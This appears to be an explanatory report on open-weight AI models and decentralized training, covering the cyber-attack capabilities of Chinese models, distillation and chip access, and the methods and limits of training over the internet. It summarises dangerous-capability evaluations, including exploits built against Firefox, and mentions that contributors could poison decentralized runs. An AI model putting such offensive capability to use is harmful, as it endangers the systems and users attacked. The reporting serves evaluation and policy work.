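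K3 was weakest at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in about 20 cases, while K3 did so in none. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests that it can break into small, badly defended companies by itself once somebody gives it initial access.

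Moonshot says it deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's cyber skills by removing cybersecurity data from its training. The released model solved 81 percent of the problems on one cyber benchmark, and the unrestricted version solved 90.5 percent. By Moonshot's account, some of the gap to closed models is now a choice. People who have the weights could try to train the missing skills back in.

Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 percent at finding known vulnerabilities on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's broader cyber score shows a lag of six to seven months, but the model is still dangerous if misused. Epoch AI used it to attack Firefox through security flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It got working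 one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

DeepSeek's V4 models are further behind but much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimates that one long run of its network attack test would cost $1.19 with V4 Pro at advertised prices, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A user could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although more attempts do not help much if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

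Recent open-weight models are good enough to earn money for their users. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on.

### How open developers keep up

Nearly all the leading open developers are Chinese, and they are short of chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, yet finds that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. If compute alone decided the matter, the lag ought to be much longer. Open developers also benefit from published methods, from the falling cost of training and from distillation. These would respond very differently if the leading closed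 laboratories changed course:

| What helps open developers | If the leading laboratories stopped | If they slowed down | If they withheld access to their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Old methods stay usable, fewer new ones appear | Continues, with fewer new ideas | Continues as long as they still publish |
| Cheaper training | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Their own compute | Continues if they can get chips | Continues if they can get chips | Continues if they can get chips |
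| Distillation | Works until open models match the last closed ones | Continues | Mostly ends |

**Published methods** can't be taken back, and sometimes knowing that something works is enough to get others started. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, which shows how quickly a new approach can spread. Open developers also come up with their own methods. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to original changes in its architecture, and Z.ai claims that a new design lets its latest model, GLM-5.4, match models three or four times its size. These are the companies' own accounts, and nobody has measured how much of the catching up comes from original methods rather than borrowed ones.

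Researchers who move between companies also take methods with them, but this probably matters less than people assume. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025.

**Training has become more efficient**, as Epoch AI's data clearly show. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 after a training run of about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 at the end of 2024 with less than a sixth of that compute. Within another year, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 146 with only about 27 percent more compute than V3, a gain nearly as fast as the frontier's. Part of that gain came from teaching the model to reason before it answers, and the figures cannot show how much came from distillation.

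Efficiency gains make last year's capabilities affordable to a company with a much smaller budget, and would do so even if the leading laboratories stopped work altogether. They do not close the gap by themselves, because closed laboratories can use the same savings to build better models.

**The developers' own compute** depends more on governments and chip suppliers than on the leading laboratories. Chinese companies got around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which relays reporting from The Information, chips abroad were decisive in developing K3. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this loophole by requiring a license to supply American chips to any foreign data center that offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s.

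That is very little for a frontier developer. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, a smaller model than K3, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, which would keep 750 H100s busy for three months even at their theoretical peak. Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

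For a while, open developers have improved their models without new large training runs. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the refinement that follows pre-training. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes that model as an upgrade of K3 with much more computing power for post-training. Closed laboratories have also shifted toward post-training. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that post-training used about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 55 percent by late 2026. Besides chips, post-training needs specialized data and practice tasks, and the Chinese industry that produces these is much younger than the American one.

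**Distillation** gives developers some of that data cheaply, because collecting answers from a closed model saves them much of the trial and error. Closed laboratories try to prevent it by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their models' full reasoning, which leaves less to copy.

There is good evidence that distillation is common. Head Topics reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese scientific publications, patents, company documents and job advertisements found that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. The companies Anthropic suspects have denied the accusations or not commented, and Moonshot denies that K3's performance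 came from distillation.

There is much less evidence on how much distillation contributes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may explain K3's poor cyber results. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a model that learns from their answers would see few examples of such help. But Moonshot may simply have put less work into hacking than into coding, which would produce the same test results.

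The delays of late 2026 are better evidence, because American laboratories and the US government tightened their restrictions at slightly different times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Sources in a Reuters report, relayed by Head Topics, blame better defenses against distillation for part of what was then a delay of a month or two. They expect the new chip rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, and to set Moonshot back by six months or more. On these estimates, losing access to chips would hurt considerably more than losing access to Claude and GPT. However, the estimates come from insiders and can't be checked, and the companies had lost only part of their access to closed models.

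Moonshot has already partly evaded the defenses by starting to distill from Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use, according to GSMinfo. Withholding access therefore achieves little for one laboratory unless the others do the same.

It is unclear whether open-weight developers could overtake the leaders if the leaders stopped. They could probably match the last closed models, in less than a year by even the slower estimates. To go further, they would have to work out for themselves what works, with far fewer chips and no stronger model to learn from. The most capable model in UK AISI's cyber evaluations, which go back to 2023, has always been a closed one, so the evaluations offer no example of how an open developer performs in the lead.

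### Why companies give the weights away

Publishing a model that was expensive to train makes more sense for a company that is behind its competitors. Few customers would pay full price for the second-best system, but many will try a free one. They can also run it on their own machines without sending data to the developer, which removes one objection to using a Chinese company's product. The developer becomes well known and can still sell access to a version it hosts.

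Moonshot now does this routinely. It sold access to K3.1 Pro from October 23 and published the weights within two weeks. Output cost $10 per million tokens, and both input and output were a third cheaper than for K3. The license keeps K3's condition for large hosting businesses, under which they pay Moonshot. Metro Libre reports that the license also requires products with over 100 million monthly users to display the model's name, which gives Moonshot free advertising.

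So far this has not earned anyone much. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together make about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Competition in China is intense, with more than 1,100 language models on the market, and the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the LiveBench comparison thinks the Chinese AI industry may not make a profit until 2030.

Investors are funding open releases. CAISI notes that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times as much. Shareholders who pay that price expect Z.ai to become very profitable, and charging for its best models would be an obvious way to try. Investors' money can sustain open releases for years, but the releases could also end quickly if the share price fell or shareholders lost patience.

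Some companies have already pulled back from releasing weights. Alibaba sells its large Qwen 4 model only through its own service. The Qwen model it lets people download, Qwen 3.8-27B, is small enough to run locally and scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta, which led the field with Llama, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights, though it later released another model, Muse Glimmer, openly. Google had not added to its open Gemma series since April. According to Tom's Hardware, the American start-up Thinking Machines now has a small open model that equals Alibaba's. Small models cost little to give away and do not compete with a company's best product, so companies seem fairly likely to keep releasing them.

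The large open models are more vulnerable because they depend on a handful of Chinese companies, above all Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Each has reasons to publish while it is behind, and those reasons would weaken if it caught up and could charge what the leaders charge. Brukhman's proposed network, which would pay people for contributing to open models, has produced nothing near this scale. If all three companies followed Alibaba, a six-month open-weight lag would grow to a year within the next six months unless somebody else replaced them.

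## How can a large model be trained over the ordinary internet?

If companies stopped publishing large open-weight models, people could try to train new ones together by pooling machines over ordinary internet connections. The main technical obstacle is data traffic, because the machines must keep exchanging their results. Avraham and colleagues put the links between volunteers at hundreds of megabits per second, compared with hundreds of gigabits inside a data center. Researchers have found ways to cut this traffic by a factor of several thousand, and groups have used these methods to train models with up to 72 billion weights.

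### Five thousand years on a home connection

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a good example of the problem. Suppose volunteers want to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. They use data parallelism, the simplest way to share the work. Each volunteer keeps a full copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. Their computer then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to change it to improve the predictions. The volunteers average their gradients, apply the same change to every copy, and move on to the next batch.

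If each number takes up 32 bits, sending a gradient and receiving the average takes

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^9 \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^6 \text{ bits per second}} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of about 63 million, so the volunteers would need

$$\frac{14.8 \times 10^{12}}{63 \times 10^6} \approx 235{,}000 \text{ updates}$$

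At eight days per update, communication alone would take more than 5,000 years. Volunteers willing to wait ten minutes per update could train a model with about 600 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

### Communicating less often

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind found that the copies do not need to communicate after every batch. The method of Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for distributed low-communication training, works like this:

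1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and a different share of the training text.
2. Each participant trains that copy alone for a fixed number of steps, usually 500. These are the inner steps.
3. Each participant subtracts the copy's new weights from the weights it started with. The difference sums up everything the copy learned during those steps.
4. The participants average their differences.
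5. They use the average to update the shared model, which is the outer step.
6. Everyone takes the updated model and starts again.

With $k$ participants, if $\theta^{(t-1)}$ stands for the shared weights at the start of round $t$ and $\theta_i^{(t)}$ for participant $i$'s weights at the end of it, the average difference is

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)} \right)$$

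The simplest outer step would subtract $\Delta^{(t)}$ from the old weights, which gives the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results by treating $\Delta^{(t)}$ like an ordinary gradient and adding momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. If several rounds in a row push a weight in the same direction, that weight moves faster.

With 500 inner steps, participants communicate 500 times less often, which would bring the 5,000 years down to about ten. The copies drift apart while they train alone, so it isn't obvious that this should work. To test it, Douillard and colleagues trained eight copies of a model with 150 million weights for 128 rounds, giving each copy text on different subjects. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, slightly better than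 the 15.30 of standard training with the same compute. Communicating even less often did little harm, as perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher with 1,000 inner steps than with 50.

Adding more copies helped less. Going from 8 copies to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Giving a single copy eight times as many updates lowered its perplexity from 16.23 to 14.72. A large group of participants therefore can't expect to make progress in proportion to its size. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million weights.

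### Sending less each time

Participants can also compress what they send. One method is quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the traffic to a quarter, and using 4 cuts it to an eighth. Another method is sparsification, which means sending only some of the changes, usually the largest.

Covenant-72B, the 2026 model whose contributors earned rewards through a blockchain, used both. Lidin and colleagues divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and had each participant send only the 64 largest changes in a block. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to identify the weight it belonged to. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, this reduced the data by a factor of

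$$\frac{4096 \times 32}{64 \times (2 + 12)} \approx 146$$

Most of the data participants sent was therefore addresses. They also trained for 30 inner steps between exchanges, so they uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full gradients at every step.

Throwing away more than 98 percent of the changes would ruin the training if they were gone for good. Error feedback prevents this. Each participant keeps a running record $e$ of everything not yet sent and adds it to the next round's changes before choosing the largest:

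$$\hat{\Delta} = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e + \Delta)\big), \qquad e_{\text{new}} = \beta e + \Delta - \hat{\Delta}$$

Here $\text{Top-}k$ picks the largest changes, $Q$ rounds them to a few bits, and $\hat{\Delta}$ is what the participant sends. The factor $\beta$, which was 0.95 for Covenant-72B, makes old leftovers fade slowly. If a weight has the same small change round after round, those changes will add up to a total large enough to send.

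### INTELLECT-1 in numbers

Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds decentralized training networks, used only DiLoCo and 8-bit updates for INTELLECT-1 in 2024. The model has 10 billion weights and learned from 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about

$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

At its largest, the run had 14 participants with eight H100s each. They trained separately for 100 inner steps, which took 38 minutes, and then exchanged their changes. At 8 bits each, 10 billion changes come to 10 gigabytes. The exchange took 7 minutes according to Epoch AI and 8.3 according to Lidin and colleagues, so the chips were training for 82 to 84 percent of the time.

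Under standard data parallelism, participants would have had to exchange four times as much data after every step. If the exchange time grew in proportion, they would have waited 28 minutes after each 23 seconds of work, leaving their chips idle 99 percent of the time.

INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. Epoch AI estimates that it would score around 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-4 scored 126. But Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with similar compute, scores about the same as INTELLECT-1. By this rough comparison, INTELLECT-1 was weak mainly because its training run was small, and training over the internet did not make it much worse.

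### Working while the data travels

With plain DiLoCo, every copy of the model sends its whole update at once and then waits. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard and other Google researchers spread out the traffic by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronizing each at a different time. The copies keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late, which makes little difference if the delay is short. Epoch AI reports that this method, with 4-bit updates, needs about 100 times less bandwidth than standard data parallelism.

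Streaming DiLoCo still makes every participant wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Each group of chips trains at its own pace, and a central program, the syncer, merges one fragment at a time from the groups that are ready. It can proceed with only one group, but if there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that more can take part. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that has crashed misses the round and catches up when it comes back.

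In a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, merging whatever arrived first kept every chip busy, but the model averaged only 25.7 on image tasks, compared with 37.6 when all groups waited for one another. Adding the short wait raised the score to 37.0 and kept the chips just as busy.

The method appeals to Google mainly because it copes well with broken hardware. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every half minute. With the chips split into eight independent groups, 88 percent of chip time went to useful work, compared with 58 percent in standard training, even though standard training could drop broken chips and continue. Both methods produced 5-billion-weight models that were about equally good.

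Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo on its own chips and network, with models of up to 9 billion weights. The training was distributed but not decentralized, since one company owned everything. Volunteers could use the same method, but they would have to trust whoever ran the syncer.

### Splitting the model between machines

In DiLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and training needs several times that much, so no home computer could take part.

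SWARM, a method Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, splits the model into stages of a few consecutive layers and gives each machine only one stage, as Pluralis-8B later did. Each machine processes a piece of text through its layers, then sends the intermediate results to a machine with the next stage. After the last stage, the corrections travel back through the earlier ones. Several machines hold copies of each stage, so training can continue if one disappears.

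The machines now have to send intermediate results constantly, but this takes a smaller share of their time as models grow. If a model's width doubles, meaning that it represents each token with twice as many numbers, the machines send twice as much data but do four times as much computing.

For a model the size of Pluralis-8B, the traffic would still be too heavy without compression. It represents each token with 5,120 numbers and reads 4,096 tokens at a time, so one set of intermediate results comes to

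$$4096 \times 5120 \times 32 \text{ bits} \approx 671 \text{ megabits}$$

That would take more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second, and the machines would have to repeat it at every stage. Pluralis Research's solution, called Protocol Models, restricts the model's layers so that they can change the intermediate results only in certain directions, about 51 in Pluralis-8B. The sender transmits 51 numbers per token, and the receiver, which already has the directions, can reconstruct all 5,120 exactly. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 100. The restriction also shrinks the model from about 12 billion weights to 8.6 billion.

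Machines that hold the same stage also have to keep their copies similar. Every 20 steps, they average 5 percent of their weights in the background, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a comparable run on a cluster of H100s. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a data center, which covered less than half as many steps. Because the reference run used the same compression and averaging, the comparison shows that unreliable volunteers did little harm, but it can't show whether the compression did.

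Volunteers also did less of the work than one might expect from the headline figure of 330 machines. Pluralis admitted about 60 at a time and let them hold only the five middle stages. It ran the first and last stages, which had about 30 percent of the computing power, on its own machines and kept four more machines in each of the other stages. The volunteers' equipment was not very ordinary either. Every machine needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, many times what a gaming computer has, so many of the "consumer" graphics cards were probably in servers.

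### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because most of the work is generating attempts at a task. A machine doing this only needs a recent version of the model, and it sends back text, which is far smaller than a gradient. A smaller group of well-connected machines uses the scored attempts to update the weights.

The machines that generate attempts would waste time if they had to wait for every update, so developers let them use a slightly outdated model, often two to five steps behind. With this asynchronous method, the machines can download new weights while they generate attempts.

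Prime Intellect used it for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run so far. To improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, more than 800 machines generated attempts at tasks. The training software scored each attempt relative to others at the same task, so the model learned nothing from a task if all the attempts got the same score. Prime Intellect threw those tasks out, so the scattered machines had to generate more attempts for every update. They used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights.

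INTELLECT-2 still needed an existing model to start from. If companies stopped releasing open models, a collective could keep refining the last good one, much as Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 from an old base model. But Z.ai is a company with a large supply of chips. Prime Intellect also trained its bigger follow-up, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. Epoch AI sees that run as preparation for larger decentralized ones, but the choice could equally mean that a company with access to a proper cluster prefers to use it.

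### How good are the resulting models?

Results have varied widely. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with earlier decentralized models and with two models trained in data centers. One of their tests was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Random guessing scores 25 percent on it. The compute figures come from the $6ND$ rule.

| Model | Where it trained | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
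|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved participants | 10 billion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B, first run | Internet, approved participants | 40 billion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open participation | 72 billion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | Data center | 65 billion | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | Data center | 70 billion | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.6 |

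Nous Research trained Consilience with its DeMo method, which exchanges compressed updates at every step and sends the larger changes first. The model did no better than guessing on MMLU and, in a rival project's comparison, scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, despite using about five times as much compute. The comparison can't separate the effect of DeMo from that of the training data or other choices.

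Covenant-72B is the best evidence that the approach can produce a decent model. It used slightly less compute than K2, beat it on three of the seven tests and trailed it on the other four. After further training as a chatbot, it did better than K2's chat version at following instructions and at competition mathematics, but worse at school mathematics, where it scored 63.9 to K2's 79.0. However, the models it was compared with in 2026 were already well behind the frontier. Meta had released one of them, Llama 2, in 2023, and Covenant-72B was trained on newer data than Llama 2.

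Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then communicated for only 70 seconds, keeping their chips busy 94.5 percent of the time. Seventy seconds seems too short for the connection speeds given in the same paper. With the compression described above, each participant's update is about 2 gigabytes. Downloading updates from 19 others at 500 megabits per second should take around ten minutes, and uploading one at 110 megabits per second should take another two minutes. The figures would fit much better if the speeds were in megabytes per second, but that is eight times faster, and most people wouldn't call it an ordinary connection. If the speeds are in megabits, the chips should have been busy closer to 60 percent of the time.

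### What decentralization costs

Some of the cost is idle time, as with INTELLECT-1's 7 minutes of waiting. The rest is harder to see. When copies train separately and then merge, each unit of compute improves the model less than it would in a single cluster. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one DiLoCo copy to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then 10,000 copies would lose a factor of

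$$1.5^{\log_8 10{,}000} \approx 6$$

A network of 10,000 copies would then need six times as much compute as a data center to train an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and 10,000 copies is far more than researchers have tried. The original DiLoCo experiments used at most 64, and Covenant-72B's training run never merged more than 20 at once.

The loss could be smaller. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo models, trained with eight copies, scored about as well on benchmarks as standard ones, and the gap narrowed as models grew. But benchmark scores are noisy, and a loss of 1.5 times may not show up in them. A network can also limit the number of copies by having several machines share each one. Pluralis-8B typically had about 15 copies of each middle stage, although volunteers contributed 330 machines over the run.

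The two kinds of inefficiency multiply. If a project needed 1.5 times as much computation because it merged copies of the model, and its chips ran only 63 percent as efficiently as in a data center, it would need 2.4 times as much hardware to finish the same job in the same time. That much extra hardware is expensive, but not prohibitively so if people are contributing machines that would otherwise sit idle.

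### Unreliable machines

Volunteers can join or leave during training. Over the 40 days of the Pluralis-8B run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The other machines keep training while a newcomer downloads the weights, so its copy is outdated by the time the download finishes and would set back the average. Pluralis therefore had each new machine receive the averaged weights for 400 steps without contributing anything, then process text for another 100 steps with its weights still excluded from the average. At about 50 seconds per step, these 500 steps took roughly seven hours.

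Machines that failed two out of three averaging rounds shut themselves down. Avraham and colleagues found in smaller tests that training suffered only when fewer than about 85 percent of machines took part in the averaging. When many volunteers left at once around step 40,000 of the main run, the model's predictions got worse but recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

Covenant-72B had a slower version of the same problem. Fewer people took part than its organizers had planned for, so they had to extend the training schedule during the run.

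### Dishonest contributors

A participant might submit nonsense to collect a reward, copy someone else's work, or try to sabotage the model. The INTELLECT-1 and Consilience training runs avoided most of these problems because only approved participants could join.

Anyone could join the training of Covenant-72B, and a program called a validator checked the updates they sent. In each round, it took a sample of the updates, applied each one to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on a small amount of text. Because the validator couldn't test every participant in every round, it also kept a running ranking of them, much like the player rankings in online games.

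To catch copying, the validator assigned each participant specific text to train on. An honest update should improve the model more on that text than on text chosen at random. If an update did the opposite, the participant had probably not done the assigned work and got a negative score. The system also scaled the updates relative to their median size, so that nobody could take over the model by sending an enormous one.

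On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used updates from 17 of them. The organizers wanted spare participants who could step in when others dropped out, so the other seven were not necessarily cheating.

Pluralis instead checked machines when they joined. Machines did not communicate with any newcomer that lacked a credential from Pluralis's Authorizer. But a participant who got around the Authorizer's software check could have sent false results without failing an averaging round.

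Covenant's method is more convincing for a network of strangers because it tests the work itself. But it only measures whether an update improves the model's predictions in general. An update could pass that test while also teaching the model something harmful. People will have more reason to attempt this as the models become more valuable.

### What has worked only at small scale

Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, because developers have not yet combined all the methods. It estimates that sending only a quarter of the changes, in 4-bit form, would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times larger with about 64 times as much compute. Streaming DiLoCo could allow another doubling in size.

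These two gains don't simply multiply, because a run with 64 times the compute would use a much more powerful set of machines, which would finish their inner steps sooner. By Epoch's formula, the 38 minutes of work between exchanges would shrink to about nine, barely enough for Streaming DiLoCo to hide seven minutes of communication. The run would still use about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, eight times as much as Covenant-72B's and nearly a fifth of GPT-4's. Covenant's heavier compression would allow an even larger run.

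There is much less evidence for some of the more extreme methods. Researchers have experimented with updates of a single bit per weight, but nobody has shown that they work in a large run. Decoupled DiLoCo has not had a large public test on machines with different owners.

The decentralized models also differ from frontier models in design. INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B are dense, meaning they use every weight for every token, while leading open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. Google's largest mixture-of-experts test of Decoupled DiLoCo used 3.8 billion weights per token, compared with about 104 billion for K3.1 Pro. Other researchers have tried placing different experts on different machines, which could suit volunteers whose machines have little memory, but none of the large internet runs has used this method.

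Covenant-72B's developers pre-trained it on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text, and later extended this to 8,192, but they did the extension offline. An AI agent that works on a programming task for hours has to keep track of far more text. Pluralis has experimented with splitting a long passage across several machines, which adds network traffic because the machines have to compare distant parts of the text.

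None of these gaps looks impossible to close, and Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to be limited more by how many machines they can gather than by bandwidth.

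## Does the concentration of computing power rule it out?

Training a frontier model without a big company requires finding enough chips, and a few big companies have already bought most AI chips. By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips take months to install, so perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were running, compared with about 40 H100-equivalents in the pool that trained Pluralis-8B.

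The world total tripled during 2025 and would reach 60 million by the end of 2026 if it tripled again. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite a slightly slower forecast, in which the number of chips doubles every nine months and reaches about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only chips designed for AI, so the gaming graphics cards that many volunteers own would add to its total.

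### Who has the chips

Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself. The industry calls the five companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers.

Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought in tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, but China would need millions to come close to the Americans.

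The companies that build the best models don't necessarily own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Likely range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
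| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million in operation. The rest are used for things like choosing what people see on Instagram, running smaller companies' models and serving cloud customers. Much of this capacity is probably unavailable to somebody who wants to compete with the leading laboratories, because the hyperscalers also own a large share of it and most of it is presumably busy. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

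The largest single site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.48 million H100-equivalents, as much computing power as 37,000 pools like the one that trained Pluralis-8B. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is second with 1.02 million. Chinese sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 for Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January 2026. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) lists only three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest.

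Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If construction goes to plan, a site that the Emirati company G42 owns in the United Arab Emirates will have about 2 million H100-equivalents in 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now. A site that Oracle is building for OpenAI in New Mexico should reach 5.1 million by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

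A building like this is hard to keep secret. Epoch AI has no power to inspect data centers, but it tracks them with satellite images, building permits and company statements. By September 2026, its database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Smaller sites are harder to find, especially those drawing less than 100 megawatts.

Companies are on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. OpenAI says it has already reached its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts of American capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Much of this must still be under contract or construction, because OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers were also about to invest more cash than their businesses generate.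 They can borrow or use savings to keep increasing their spending, but only for a while.

Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia accounted for 65.5 percent of the AI computing power that the five main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google had 22 percent, AMD and Amazon about 5 percent each, and Huawei 3 percent. The American designers don't make the chips themselves and depend largely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

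AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data as fast as they can process it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, so its total computing power would still be about 100 times Huawei's. Nvidia's shipments in late 2025 were only 22 times Huawei's, so if both estimates are right, Huawei fell much further behind in 2026.

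A decentralized network can spread the ownership of chips over thousands of people, but it has no other place to get them.

### Catching up by a factor of four a year

In December 2025 Epoch AI compared the largest decentralized training runs with the largest runs at the frontier. The decentralized ones used about 1,000 times less compute. They had also grown much faster, by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs had recently grown about 5 times a year. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of $20/5 = 4$ each year. If $G$ is the size of the gap, the number of years it takes to close is

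$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln 4}$$

This gives five years for a gap of 1,000. Epoch AI says five and a half years, which would require a gap of about 2,000 ($4^{5.5}$).

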